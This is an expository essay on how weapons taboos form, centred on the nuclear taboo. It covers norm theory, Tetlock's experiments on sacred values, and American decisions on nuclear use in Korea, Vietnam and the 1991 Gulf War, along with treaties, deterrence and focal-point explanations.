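# Taboos on weapons and technologies: how they formed and whether new ones can be built

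## What a weapons taboo is and how one could be shown to exist

A weapons taboo is a shared belief that decent states do not use a particular weapon. The belief is so strong that even proposing to use the weapon seems wrong or dangerous. Political scientists most often apply the term to nuclear weapons and poison gas. Similarly strong prohibitions exist outside war, such as the one on human cloning.

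Such prohibitions are unusual. New weapons often provoke outrage, but it mostly fades. A church council condemned the crossbow in 1139, many knights thought early firearms cowardly, and some naval officers thought the submarine underhand, but armies and navies adopted all three. In the 1950s much of the American leadership expected nuclear weapons to go the same way. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. Two years later, Lieutenant General James Gavin gave cost, effectiveness and ease of handling as the reasons. Engineers later built smaller, less destructive nuclear weapons, but no state has used any nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

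A record of non-use does not by itself show a taboo. States leave many weapons unused because they fear retaliation, the weapon works badly, or they have something better. The claim that a taboo exists needs separate evidence that something beyond these reasons holds leaders back.

### Norm, tradition, taboo and stigma

Take one act as the example throughout: a government at war becomes the first to use a nuclear weapon.

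*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. One such norm would be that a responsible state does not use nuclear weapons first. It would constrain only governments that want to count as responsible states. Following a norm brings approval and breaking it brings disapproval, which distinguishes it from a mere regularity in what states do. A norm need not be good to meet this definition. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery rested on norms that slaveholders sincerely thought right.

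A tradition of non-use is weaker than a taboo. On this account, governments have gone decades without using nuclear weapons because each new leader knows the record and sees more risk than gain in breaking it. Leaders don't need to feel any revulsion at the weapons. If a crisis made first use look advantageous, a leader restrained only by the tradition would weigh the gain against the value of the precedent, and might well choose the gain.

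A taboo keeps people from making that calculation at all. Tannenwald defines it as a particularly forceful prohibition that protects people from behaviour they see as dangerous. For her, the taboo is the belief about the act, not the non-use itself. The nuclear prohibition also has what she calls a bright line, a boundary clear enough that everyone can tell when someone has crossed it. Using one small warhead on a battlefield would cross it, just as striking a city would.

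Stigma is the disgrace that goes with all this. In the example, it would fall on both the government that fired the weapon and the weapon itself, which people would come to find abhorrent no matter who owned it.

The nuclear case fits the word "taboo" imperfectly, as Tannenwald concedes. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and prepare to use them, which makes the case unlike, say, the Hindu taboo on eating beef. No treaty expressly forbade use when she wrote. One has done so since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. She answers that a taboo exists partly because people believe it does. Leaders were already speaking of a nuclear taboo in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use, and if they saw use as taboo, that belief could shape their choices. This is plausible, but leaders may also talk of a taboo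 without feeling one, so she looks for evidence in institutions and behaviour as well as in speech.

### What it means to find something unthinkable

The best account of how a taboo feels from the inside comes from psychological research on hospitals and elections rather than war. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) starts from sacred values, which a community treats as too important to weigh against ordinary goods such as money. It distinguishes taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against an ordinary one (a child's life against a budget), from tragic trade-offs, which set two sacred values against each other (one child's life against another's). Its central idea is that merely considering a taboo trade-off damages the sacred value, so observers can be expected to condemn a person for thinking about it at all.

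They tested this on 228 participants, each of whom read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital administrator. In the tragic versions, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. In the taboo versions, he could save a five-year-old named Johnny, but the transplant would cost a million dollars that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. The versions also differed in what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Participants rated him and his decision, and the researchers combined several of the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

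When the administrator had to choose between two lives, participants were less outraged if he thought for a long time (an average of 3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). When he had to choose between a life and money, the pattern reversed, with outrage averaging 4.48 after long thought and 3.23 after a quick decision. Even when he saved Johnny, outrage was 3.43 if he had agonised over the money first, compared with 1.51 if he decided at once. Participants who had read a taboo version were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, a reaction that Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing.

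In a companion experiment, the same team recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them about buying and selling votes, organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. The students who were angriest at these trades also tended to favour punishing people who failed to punish those who made them. So a taboo belongs to a particular community, whose members police each other as well as the offender.

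In the nuclear example, the model predicts that an adviser who studied a first strike carefully and then recommended against it would still lose standing with colleagues. But nobody in these experiments was deciding about war, and Tetlock and colleagues warn that what people declare about sacred values can differ from what they choose. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reviews later research showing that people who react with outrage to a taboo trade-off often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. An argument that a nuclear strike would save money should therefore repel people, but an argument that it would save soldiers' lives may not, because it weighs lives against other lives. President Truman's lasting defence of the bombing of Hiroshima was that it saved soldiers' lives.

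### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a norm's life cycle in three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people or groups promoting a new norm) try to persuade an initial set of states to adopt it. One was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted a treaty protecting medical staff and the wounded. He needed the organisation as a platform, and he had to overcome commanders' existing view that captured medical personnel were spoils of war.

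If enough states accept the norm, a norm cascade follows, in which other states adopt it quickly because many already have. Governments' motives also change, and they now join to look legitimate abroad and at home, to belong, and to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Professional training contributes to this, as when armies teach recruits the laws of war, but habit contributes more.

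Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm seldom tips, or begins to spread rapidly, before about a third of states have adopted it. The clearest figures are for women's suffrage. Between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, twenty states gave women the vote, roughly a third of those then in existence, and all did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including countries with no domestic pressure at all. The landmine ban also fits this pattern. About 60 states, again around a third, supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

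The one-third figure should be treated with caution. Finnemore and Sikkink call it a tentative hypothesis and say that nobody had yet explained theoretically why norms tip. It also comes from norms that did cascade, so it can't show how often a third of states signed up and nothing more happened. Some states also matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink define a critical state as one whose absence would compromise the purpose of the norm. Britain and France, which produced landmines, therefore mattered more to the ban than a country that neither made nor used them. For nuclear weapons, the critical states are clearly the ones that own them. Tannenwald reports that the United States and other nuclear powers consistently voted against the General Assembly resolutions that declared nuclear use illegal. The number of supporters would therefore have been weak evidence of whether the norm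 constrained any state that could break it.

### Four pathways to a taboo

Tannenwald describes four pathways by which a prohibition grows stronger, and only one of them, pressure from society, looks much like Dunant's campaign. In this pathway, movements and international organisations publicise a danger, change how people talk about it, and make a policy politically damaging for the officials who defend it.

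States can also work to delegitimise a rival's weapon. A government that is behind in some weapon has good reason to call it barbarous, and its rival has good reason to defend it. The effort can work even if it is insincere. The Soviet Union proposed banning nuclear use while building its own arsenal, and American leaders dismissed the proposal as propaganda, but according to Tannenwald the exchange still drew both governments into disarmament talks and strengthened the general case against nuclear weapons.

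Decisions by individual leaders are a third pathway. A president may refuse to use a weapon out of conscience or because he concludes that it has no military value. Either way, his refusal sets a precedent for his successors.

Finally, repetition can turn restraint into obligation, much as custom becomes binding in international law. States may hold back at first by luck, or because they have few bombs, are not ready, or are afraid. After enough years, people come to expect the restraint and then to feel that states owe it. Because moral restraint can grow out of prudent restraint in this way, the two are hard to tell apart, and evidence that a practice began in fear does not show that fear still sustains it.

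Campaigners usually win support for a new prohibition by presenting it as a case of one that people already accept, a technique called grafting. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the political scientist Richard Price's finding that the association of gas with poison, which states had already prohibited, helped to sustain the ban on chemical weapons. Opponents can resist such a comparison. After Hiroshima, the US War Department played down the evidence of radiation sickness, which Tannenwald attributes to unease that people would class the bomb with poison gas.

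Scholars disagree about how much a weapons taboo depends on the weapon itself and how much on grafting, which means linking a new norm to an older one. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argue that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to injury is short. Price disagrees, at least about gas, which he thinks is no more terrible than other weapons that nobody has prohibited in the same way. If he is right, horror is never enough to create a taboo, and somebody has to connect the weapon to an older rule. In later work on landmines, however, Price found that graphic images of injured bodies helped campaigners a great deal. The two positions are probably closer than they look, since linking a weapon to the rule against harming innocents requires innocents who are visibly harmed.

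### Why else a weapon might go unused

In almost every case, four explanations other than a taboo could account for a weapon not being used. The most familiar is fear of retaliation, where each side holds back because the other would respond in kind. The weapon may also have little military use, for example because it drifts with the wind or contaminates ground that one's own troops must cross. It may cost too much for what it does, or a substitute may do the job better.

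These explanations do not always predict restraint. Gavin listed cost among the reasons nuclear weapons would become ordinary. Tannenwald argues that the strategic stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form, so retaliation cannot fully explain the taboo's origin.

Substitutes are harder to interpret as evidence of a taboo. Tannenwald counts the build-up of conventional alternatives to nuclear weapons as behavioural evidence for the taboo, arguing that states were downgrading a weapon they felt unable to use. A sceptic could argue that states acquired better conventional weapons first and then needed nuclear ones less. Choosing between these explanations would require evidence of the order of events and of what planners said at the time.

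A subtler rival explanation accepts that a norm exists but denies that morality has much to do with it. The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points, solutions on which people converge because they stand out. Self-interested states might settle on "no nuclear weapons at all" because it is a far easier limit to agree on than "only small ones". Tannenwald replies that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons did not stand out naturally. People had to draw it, and then defend it as engineers produced smaller warheads. Her reply counts against the idea that the technology dictated the line, but governments may still keep the line mainly because it is useful to them. In a later interview, SGI Quarterly's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2010), she called deterrence an important but insufficient explanation and said that the taboo reflects both morality and self-interest. The realistic question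 about any weapon is therefore how much of the restraint would remain if it no longer served states' interests.

### Tests that separate a taboo from prudence

Any test for a taboo must measure the norm separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain, as Finnemore and Sikkink insist. It is circular to infer a taboo from the non-use of a weapon and then explain the non-use by the taboo.

The most direct test of a taboo is whether a state holds back from using a weapon when it faces no threat of retaliation. If a nuclear-armed state refrains from using nuclear weapons against an enemy that has none and has no protector likely to retaliate for it, deterrence cannot explain the restraint. Other explanations remain possible, such as a lack of worthwhile targets, so the test is informative only where military advisers thought the weapon would work. A leader who refrains for fear of outrage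 among allies is a mixed case, because he may feel no taboo himself but is responding to one that others hold.

Another sign of a taboo is that nobody considers using the weapon. Tetlock's account predicts this, and so does internalisation, because people who have absorbed a norm do not discuss whether to follow it. The strongest norms are therefore the hardest to observe. But useless weapons also go unmentioned in the minutes of meetings. The lack of discussion counts as evidence of a taboo when the weapon was available, staff had plans for it, the war was going badly, and still nobody raised it. Even then, historians need complete archives to establish that nobody did.

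What violators say is easier to study. A government that recognises a norm explains why it broke it, while one that sees no norm uses the weapon without justifying itself. Finnemore and Sikkink take American explanations of why the United States had to keep landmines in Korea as proof that it recognised the emerging norm against them. A government that denies using a weapon has apparently concluded that no excuse would be accepted. Denial is therefore a sign of a stronger prohibition than justification is, though a regime may also lie to avoid sanctions or keep a military secret. Denial is better evidence of how the violator expects others to react than of whether it believes the weapon is wrong.

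The remaining test is whether third parties punish violations. If deterrence alone restrained states, the victim and its allies would retaliate, but other states would have little reason to. When distant states accept serious losses to punish a violator, they are treating the act as an offence against a shared rule. Finnemore and Sikkink credit the institutions built around chemical and biological weapons with making possible the near-universal sanctions and intrusive inspections that Iraq faced after the 1991 Gulf War. But Iraq had also just invaded Kuwait, and many governments had other reasons to keep it weak, so this example is less clear evidence of a taboo. Better evidence would be a state giving up an ally or valuable trade solely because of the violation.

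### The failures have to count

All these ideas came mostly from studying prohibitions that succeeded, which distorts the lessons. Finnemore and Sikkink list norm entrepreneurs and organisational platforms as common elements in the successful creation of most new norms. The temperance campaign against alcohol had both, and many of its campaigners had also worked against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it never reached a tipping point, so those elements cannot be sufficient. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that drinking lacked a clear innocent victim, and that norms against smoking and drinking may have grown stronger once people learned about second-hand smoke and harm to unborn children. This explanation is reasonable, but they reached it knowing how the campaigns had turned out.

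Studying weapons bans introduces another bias, because governments most readily give up weapons they can spare. A list of successful bans will therefore probably include too many weapons of doubtful value, and it will make campaigning look more effective than it is. To correct for this, researchers can compare each success with failed attempts to ban weapons that armies wanted, such as the crossbow and the submarine, and ask what the successful campaigns had that the others lacked.

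## How the taboo on nuclear use formed, 1945 to 1991

Armed forces wanted the atomic bomb, and in August 1945 most Americans were glad their side had it. In the first poll that Gallup (2005) lists on the subject, taken from 10 to 15 August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities and 10 percent disapproved. A month later Gallup's founder wrote that the public believed the bomb had hastened the end of the war and pointed the way to useful atomic energy.

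Officials mostly felt the same. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. American aircraft had already killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people in one firebombing raid on Tokyo in March 1945, more than the 70,000 to 80,000 who died immediately at Hiroshima. The air force saw the new bomb as a faster way to destroy cities, which its crews were already doing, and its early plans for the next war called for dropping the bomb on enemy cities. The only protests came from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb.

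Tannenwald's article *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) compares American decisions in four wars and traces how the burden of justification shifted after 1945. In 1945 the few officials with doubts about using nuclear weapons had to justify themselves, but twenty years later that burden fell on anyone who proposed even studying their use.

### Setting the bomb apart, 1945 to 1948

President Truman took the first step on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when he saw reports and photographs of the damage and ordered a halt to atomic bombing. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had offered to surrender that day, so he also had a practical reason to wait. But the order meant that any further atomic attack would need his express approval, and presidents have kept that power ever since.

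In 1946 the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, took custody of the bombs. Tannenwald quotes Truman explaining that he refused to hand them to the military because the bomb wiped out women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. His scruples limited who could order the use of nuclear weapons but did little to limit how many the country built. He began an enormous build-up and put these weapons at the centre of American defence.

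The United Nations took up the distinction almost at once. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research for the US government, had drafted the phrase for a joint statement with Britain and Canada two months earlier, and he later said he had been thinking mainly of biological weapons. In August 1948 another UN body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect.

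The definition was first used to divide up work, since a commission on conventional weapons had to know which weapons fell outside its remit. It later had much larger effects, because it grouped the atomic bomb with poison gas, which many states had already renounced, and left out the incendiary bombs that had burned Tokyo. Tannenwald calls this a permissive effect, meaning that a taboo on one class of weapons can draw disapproval away from others that kill as many people.

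American officials worried about the comparison with poison gas before the UN formally made it. Germany and the Allies had used gas in the First World War but not against each other on the battlefield in the Second. In June 1945 the Franck report, written by a group of atomic scientists, suggested that public disapproval might make the atomic bomb unusable in the same way. After the war General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, helped the War Department play down radiation sickness. A former aide to Stimson wrote in 1946 that the plan had been to explode the bomb high enough to limit radioactive poisoning, so that nobody could accuse the United States of using poison gas. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks this was probably untrue, because planners chose the height for its blast effect and gave little thought to radiation before Hiroshima. The claim still shows that by 1946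 at least one insider thought the comparison damaging enough to need an answer.

### Korea: an objection without a settled rule

The Korean War began in June 1950, less than five years after Hiroshima, and was a serious test of whether the United States would use nuclear weapons again. American forces came close to defeat twice. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 but could barely threaten the United States with one.

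Public opinion had already shifted. Earlier that year the World Peace Council, a communist-led organisation, had launched the Stockholm petition for a ban on nuclear weapons, which Tannenwald says gathered 500 million signatures. That figure is a poor measure of free opinion, because so many of the signatures came from communist countries, where refusing to sign could be risky. The petition was also partly a strategic tool, and Chinese leaders supported it in the hope of inhibiting American nuclear use in Korea. But Americans who had no sympathy for the petition were uneasy about nuclear use too. In August 1950, with UN troops facing possible defeat, Gallup found that 60 percent of the public opposed using the atomic bomb in Korea and 28 percent supported it. This was well before fallout became a popular cause. The poll shows that the public's approval of the 1945 bombings did not carry over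 to the next war, though respondents might have feared a world war rather than thought nuclear use wrong in itself.

When Truman let slip at a press conference in November 1950 that atomic weapons were under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Diplomats reported that Third World officials were saying Americans would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans. Earlier that month, a State Department official had warned that the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". He thought that even if using it did no more damage than conventional bombing, the effect on world opinion would be vastly different.

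The Joint Chiefs of Staff also had military objections. The United States had few bombs and might need them in Europe, Korea seemed to offer few good targets, and an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Much of this was ordinary prudence, but Tannenwald points out that officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to find far more targets than those who did not. She also suggests that the army was unready to use the bomb in 1950 partly because Truman's distaste for it had slowed preparations for battlefield use. This second argument is harder to accept, because a small stockpile and untrained troops would have held back even a president with no scruples about the bomb.

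One episode isolates Truman's own view fairly well. The air force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, had the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal dropped on a dam on the Yalu River, and it barely marked the dam. He reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy it. According to Dean Rusk, then a senior State Department official, Truman refused to use one, even though the target was military.

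Rusk objected that all-out war would have meant destroying Chinese cities, and that Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations. This objection differs from a taboo. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) distinguish the belief that nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves from the belief that they are wrong because they kill civilians. Only the first belief would rule out firing a small warhead at troops in open country. Most of the surviving moral statements from Truman's circle express the second, and several come from memoirs written decades later, when everybody knew which view was respectable.

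The evidence is better for Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, because it comes from minutes of secret meetings. The National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea seven times that spring. Bombs were no longer scarce, as the stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187. Eisenhower thought tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, would be cheaper than conventional ammunition, and he suggested the Kaesong area as a target. But public opinion bothered him and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. On 31 March they agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Dulles conceded that the United States could not use the bomb given world opinion at the time.

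These men had no reason to invent a moral constraint when talking privately to their own advisers, and they resented the one they described, so the minutes are the best evidence that a taboo was forming by 1953. They are also evidence of how little it could be relied on. In May the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, to take effect the following year if peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, then hit them with atomic weapons in the open. A few weeks later China accepted terms, and the war ended in July. Tannenwald concludes only that the taboo prevented a casual resort to nuclear weapons and gained time. Avoiding their use also took Chinese forbearance, or luck.

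### The government's campaign and the movement against testing

After the Korean War, the Eisenhower administration tried to have nuclear weapons treated as ordinary weapons. NSC 162/2, a policy paper of October 1953, said that in war they would be "as available for use as other munitions". In December 1954 NATO adopted a policy of using tactical nuclear weapons first against a Soviet conventional attack, and the United States shipped large numbers of them to Europe.

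Dulles publicly tried to break down what he called the false distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. At a press conference in December 1954, he described atomic weapons as the latest stage in a general growth of destructive power and recalled what Allied bombing had done to German cities. He made a better argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 1957, writing that engineers could now confine a nuclear weapon's blast and radiation largely to its target, so its use need not involve vast destruction. This directly addressed the objection that nuclear weapons killed civilians indiscriminately. He was in effect asking the world to stop counting small warheads as weapons of mass destruction, a category the UN had defined in 1948.

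His timing was bad because in March 1954 the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the fallout had sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists were already finding strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk. Nuclear weapons could now expose children in Ohio or Osaka to radiation in peacetime.

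The movement that followed was strongest in North America, Western Europe and Japan. It included the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in the United States and Pugwash, an international group of scientists. Members circulated petitions and bought newspaper advertisements, and from 1957 some trespassed on weapons sites or sailed into testing zones. In April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, a physician known worldwide as a humanitarian, warned in a radio appeal that rising radioactivity would be a catastrophe for the human race.

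Tannenwald credits the movement with changing how people saw nuclear weapons. In 1945 people thought of them as very big explosives, but by the late 1950s they also thought of them as poisons, closer to chemical and biological weapons, a comparison Groves had tried to prevent. Western governments' own conduct helped the movement. They watched peace groups, tried to derail their meetings, suppressed information about radiation and spread propaganda they sometimes knew was false. The movement's scientists therefore mattered as a source of facts as well as of moral pressure.

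The effect on Eisenhower is unusually well documented. In 1958 he told Dulles that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the administration's policy of massive retaliation. That August, when advisers reported enthusiastically on recent tests, he replied that the new weapons were tremendously powerful but less powerful than world opinion. Dulles had told colleagues in 1957 that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, people would see it as a ruthless military power, as they had seen Germany. Neither man had changed his mind about the weapons, and Dulles still expected opinion to shift in their favor eventually.

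Protesters could not have done this alone. The Soviet Union was also pressing for a ban on nuclear use, which would have benefited it because its conventional army was larger and the United States depended more on nuclear weapons. Tannenwald argues that Washington could have dismissed the Soviet campaign as propaganda if Western citizens and non-nuclear governments had not been making the same demand. This seems right, but it makes it very hard to say how much each of the three contributed.

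### Vietnam: refusing to study the option

By the time American troops were fighting in Vietnam, the senior officials who would have had to recommend nuclear use were against it. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first and that both agreed. Rusk, by then Secretary of State, held nearly the same view, except possibly in the case of a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. NATO's official policy still relied on threatening to use nuclear weapons first, though these officials had privately decided against doing so.

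The military case for using nuclear weapons was stronger in Vietnam than in Korea. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later said that low-yield weapons could have decisively destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He also said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played very little part, if any, in the decision not to use them. The Joint Chiefs estimated in 1964 that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese intervention.

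In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, gave State Department planners a talk on hypothetical weapons. These would use a small nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives. In one design, the nuclear explosion would occur above the battlefield but have only conventional effects on the target. In another, it would occur inside the United States. The planners found the physics interesting but opposed every version. Cohen concluded that the type of explosive and the place of detonation did not matter to them, and that setting off any nuclear explosive in war was "a political taboo".

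This is the clearest evidence from the period for a prohibition on the weapon itself. Cohen's design avoided the civilian deaths that troubled Truman and Rusk, but his audience still objected. His account is also useful because he thought their attitude foolish. However, he was disappointed at failing to sell them the weapon, and they may have had political worries that they did not explain to him.

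Other records fit his account. In September 1967 an aide listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last was to create a wasteland in southern North Vietnam with low-yield nuclear weapons, which he called "virtually unthinkable". In March 1968 a group of elder statesmen advising Johnson also dismissed nuclear weapons as "unthinkable", with no recorded discussion.

The exception was Khe Sanh, a base where North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines in early 1968. At the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington shut it down for fear of leaks. The story got out anyway, and Johnson was furious at the talk of nuclear plans. Top officials had discussed the subject, very reluctantly, at several meetings, and Johnson kept asking his generals to assure him that conventional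 forces would be enough. So officials could still contemplate nuclear use in 1968, but Johnson badly wanted never to have to decide on it, and officials feared being caught studying it.

At a 1997 conference, McNamara insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision. He said he and his colleagues thought that using nuclear weapons was militarily undesirable and morally unacceptable. Tannenwald doubts that opinion mattered so little, given how much it shaped the rest of the war. In 1965, for example, Under Secretary of State George Ball had warned Johnson that if the United States used nuclear weapons against China, it would be accused of using them only against non-whites.

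Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, had no such scruples. That year his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few associates drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a huge escalation against North Vietnam. It included possible nuclear strikes on mountain passes along the main supply route, and a separate, more secret study covered the rail lines to China. Nixon cancelled the operation after mass demonstrations in October. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, apparently opposed nuclear use because Nixon might lose the 1972 election over it. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in a concrete crisis, but Tannenwald thinks he overstated this.

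Nixon was responding to a taboo that other people held, and his case shows that this kind of restraint depends on their finding out. Tannenwald sees little reason to doubt that he would have used tactical nuclear weapons if he could have done it secretly, as he did when he bombed Cambodia. Nobody can hide a nuclear explosion, and that may have restrained Nixon more than any principle did.

### The Gulf War: a decision hardly anyone had to make

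Almost none of the practical reasons against using nuclear weapons applied in the 1991 war against Iraq. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the Cold War was ending, so Soviet intervention was unlikely. Iraqi troops were massed in open desert, where a small warhead would have killed soldiers and few civilians. American and allied ships in the region carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. Planners feared heavy casualties, especially if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons.

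Even so, the question barely reached senior officials. Military planners examined nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack, but the regional command did not write nuclear options into its war plans, and a Pentagon official said that nuclear weapons "were not part of our mindset". At Camp David in December 1990, President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not answer even a chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons. Meanwhile, other members of his government were making nuclear threats, some vague and others much more explicit. The threats were a bluff, and the officials who made them must have thought that Saddam Hussein might doubt the strength of the taboo.

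Tannenwald accepts that the coalition was winning easily without nuclear weapons, but replies that this explains their non-use only if they were already seen as a last resort, which is what needs explaining. A commander who says he doesn't need nuclear weapons has already set them apart from ordinary weapons such as artillery.

That reply explains the language officials used better than it explains the decision. An army with precise conventional weapons and command of the air would have had little use for a nuclear strike even without a stigma. The Gulf War was therefore a much weaker test of the taboo than Vietnam, where the United States preferred losing to using the bomb. The war's best evidence for the taboo is Bush's decision in advance not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons, since many people would have thought such an attack justified a nuclear response.

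### What declarations and treaties added

Tannenwald thinks the taboo had largely prevailed over rival views by the start of the 1960s. Nearly all the international agreements on nuclear weapons came later, so they cannot have created it, but they could make it harder to reverse.

In November 1961 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 1653, which called for a ban on the use of nuclear weapons and equated their use with crimes against humanity. Newly independent and non-aligned states now had enough votes to pass such resolutions over the opposition of the United States and its NATO allies. The resolution was not binding, but the Assembly kept passing similar ones, and each obliged nuclear governments to defend their policies in public. This pressure is evident in a 1966 State Department telegram, in which officials argued for promising not to attack non-nuclear states, partly to encourage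 countries to join the coming Non-Proliferation Treaty and partly because a small concession would help them resist calls for a no-first-use pledge.

The test ban came more directly from the protest movement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing in 1958 and agreed in 1963 to stop all but underground tests. Tannenwald says that states had never before banned the testing of a weapon, and that the ban confirmed the special status of nuclear arms. The three governments gave up little, though, because they went on testing and improving their warheads underground. The treaty got rid of the fallout that had frightened people but did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war.

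The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did not forbid use either. It committed five nuclear powers to pursue disarmament and most other states not to acquire the bomb. It helped the taboo mainly by limiting the number of governments that could break it, which gave restraint time to become a habit. During the negotiations, the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to leave room for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as using bombs for excavation, while the American arms control agency wanted the treaty to cover every nuclear explosion. The United States abandoned its peaceful explosions programme in 1974, partly over doubts about feasibility and environmental damage. Thomas Schelling thought the decisive argument was that such explosions would accustom the world to nuclear blasts and weaken the belief that they were inherently evil.

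Some agreements did partly restrict use. The United States accepted its first legal limit on use when it joined the arrangements for the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, which date from 1967. In 1978 the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but these promises were political and not legally binding.

None of this amounted to a general prohibition, and later attempts did not produce one that the nuclear powers accepted. In a 1996 opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the World Court found that the use or threat of nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. It could not decide whether this held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Nuclear governments say they keep the weapons for exactly that situation. Goddard and Larkin report that activists helped rally 122 states behind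 the prohibition treaty of 2017, far more than the third of states at which norms are supposed to start spreading quickly, but none of the 122 had nuclear weapons.

The strongest argument that these agreements and declarations mattered is that they shifted the burden of proof. A president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon in 1991 would have had to justify it in more places, and against more earlier promises, than Truman did in 1945. The argument is untested, because nobody has had to give that justification. Governments also refused a binding rule against nuclear use for half a century, and the United States did so to keep the threat of first use that protected its allies.

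### Deterrence, focal points and tradition

Deterrence is the usual alternative to Tannenwald's account. It is a strong explanation for why the two superpowers did not use nuclear weapons against each other from the late 1950s, but it explains poorly why states did not use them against opponents that could not retaliate. Besides Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, Tannenwald's 2007 book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, lists Britain's 1982 war with Argentina over the Falklands and the Soviet Union's failed war in Afghanistan as examples. The book also raises the reverse puzzle of why China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq all attacked the forces of nuclear-armed states if nuclear weapons are so frightening.

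Defenders of deterrence can answer part of this. Goddard and Larkin point out that the theory contains two ideas, that retaliation would do terrible harm and that it would be likely. If the harm would be great enough, even a remote chance of it will make leaders careful. American officials in the 1960s did worry that using nuclear weapons would widen the war to China and then perhaps to the Soviet Union, and this fear explains more of their restraint in Vietnam than Bundy's recollection suggests. But it doesn't explain American restraint in Iraq in 1991, when no patron was going to retaliate on Saddam Hussein's behalf.

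Schelling's focal point, the simple limit on which enemies can converge, does not require anyone to find nuclear weapons abhorrent. Dulles could call the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons false, but in Schelling's view it was real because other people believed in it. This explains the reaction to Cohen's designs well, since they would have crossed that line however little damage they did. It also fits the uproar of 1977 and 1978 over the neutron bomb, a small warhead with reduced blast and increased radiation. Critics feared that it would make nuclear war seem more acceptable, and President Carter decided not to build it, although the American arsenal had many far more destructive warheads.

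The focal-point theory is weakest on the 1950s. The United States, the strongest military power in the world, spent most of that decade trying to erase the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons and failed. Focal points do not explain that failure, but the petitions, UN votes and fallout described in Tannenwald's history do. It is also unclear what a tacit bargain would mean against an enemy like Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons to hold back in return.

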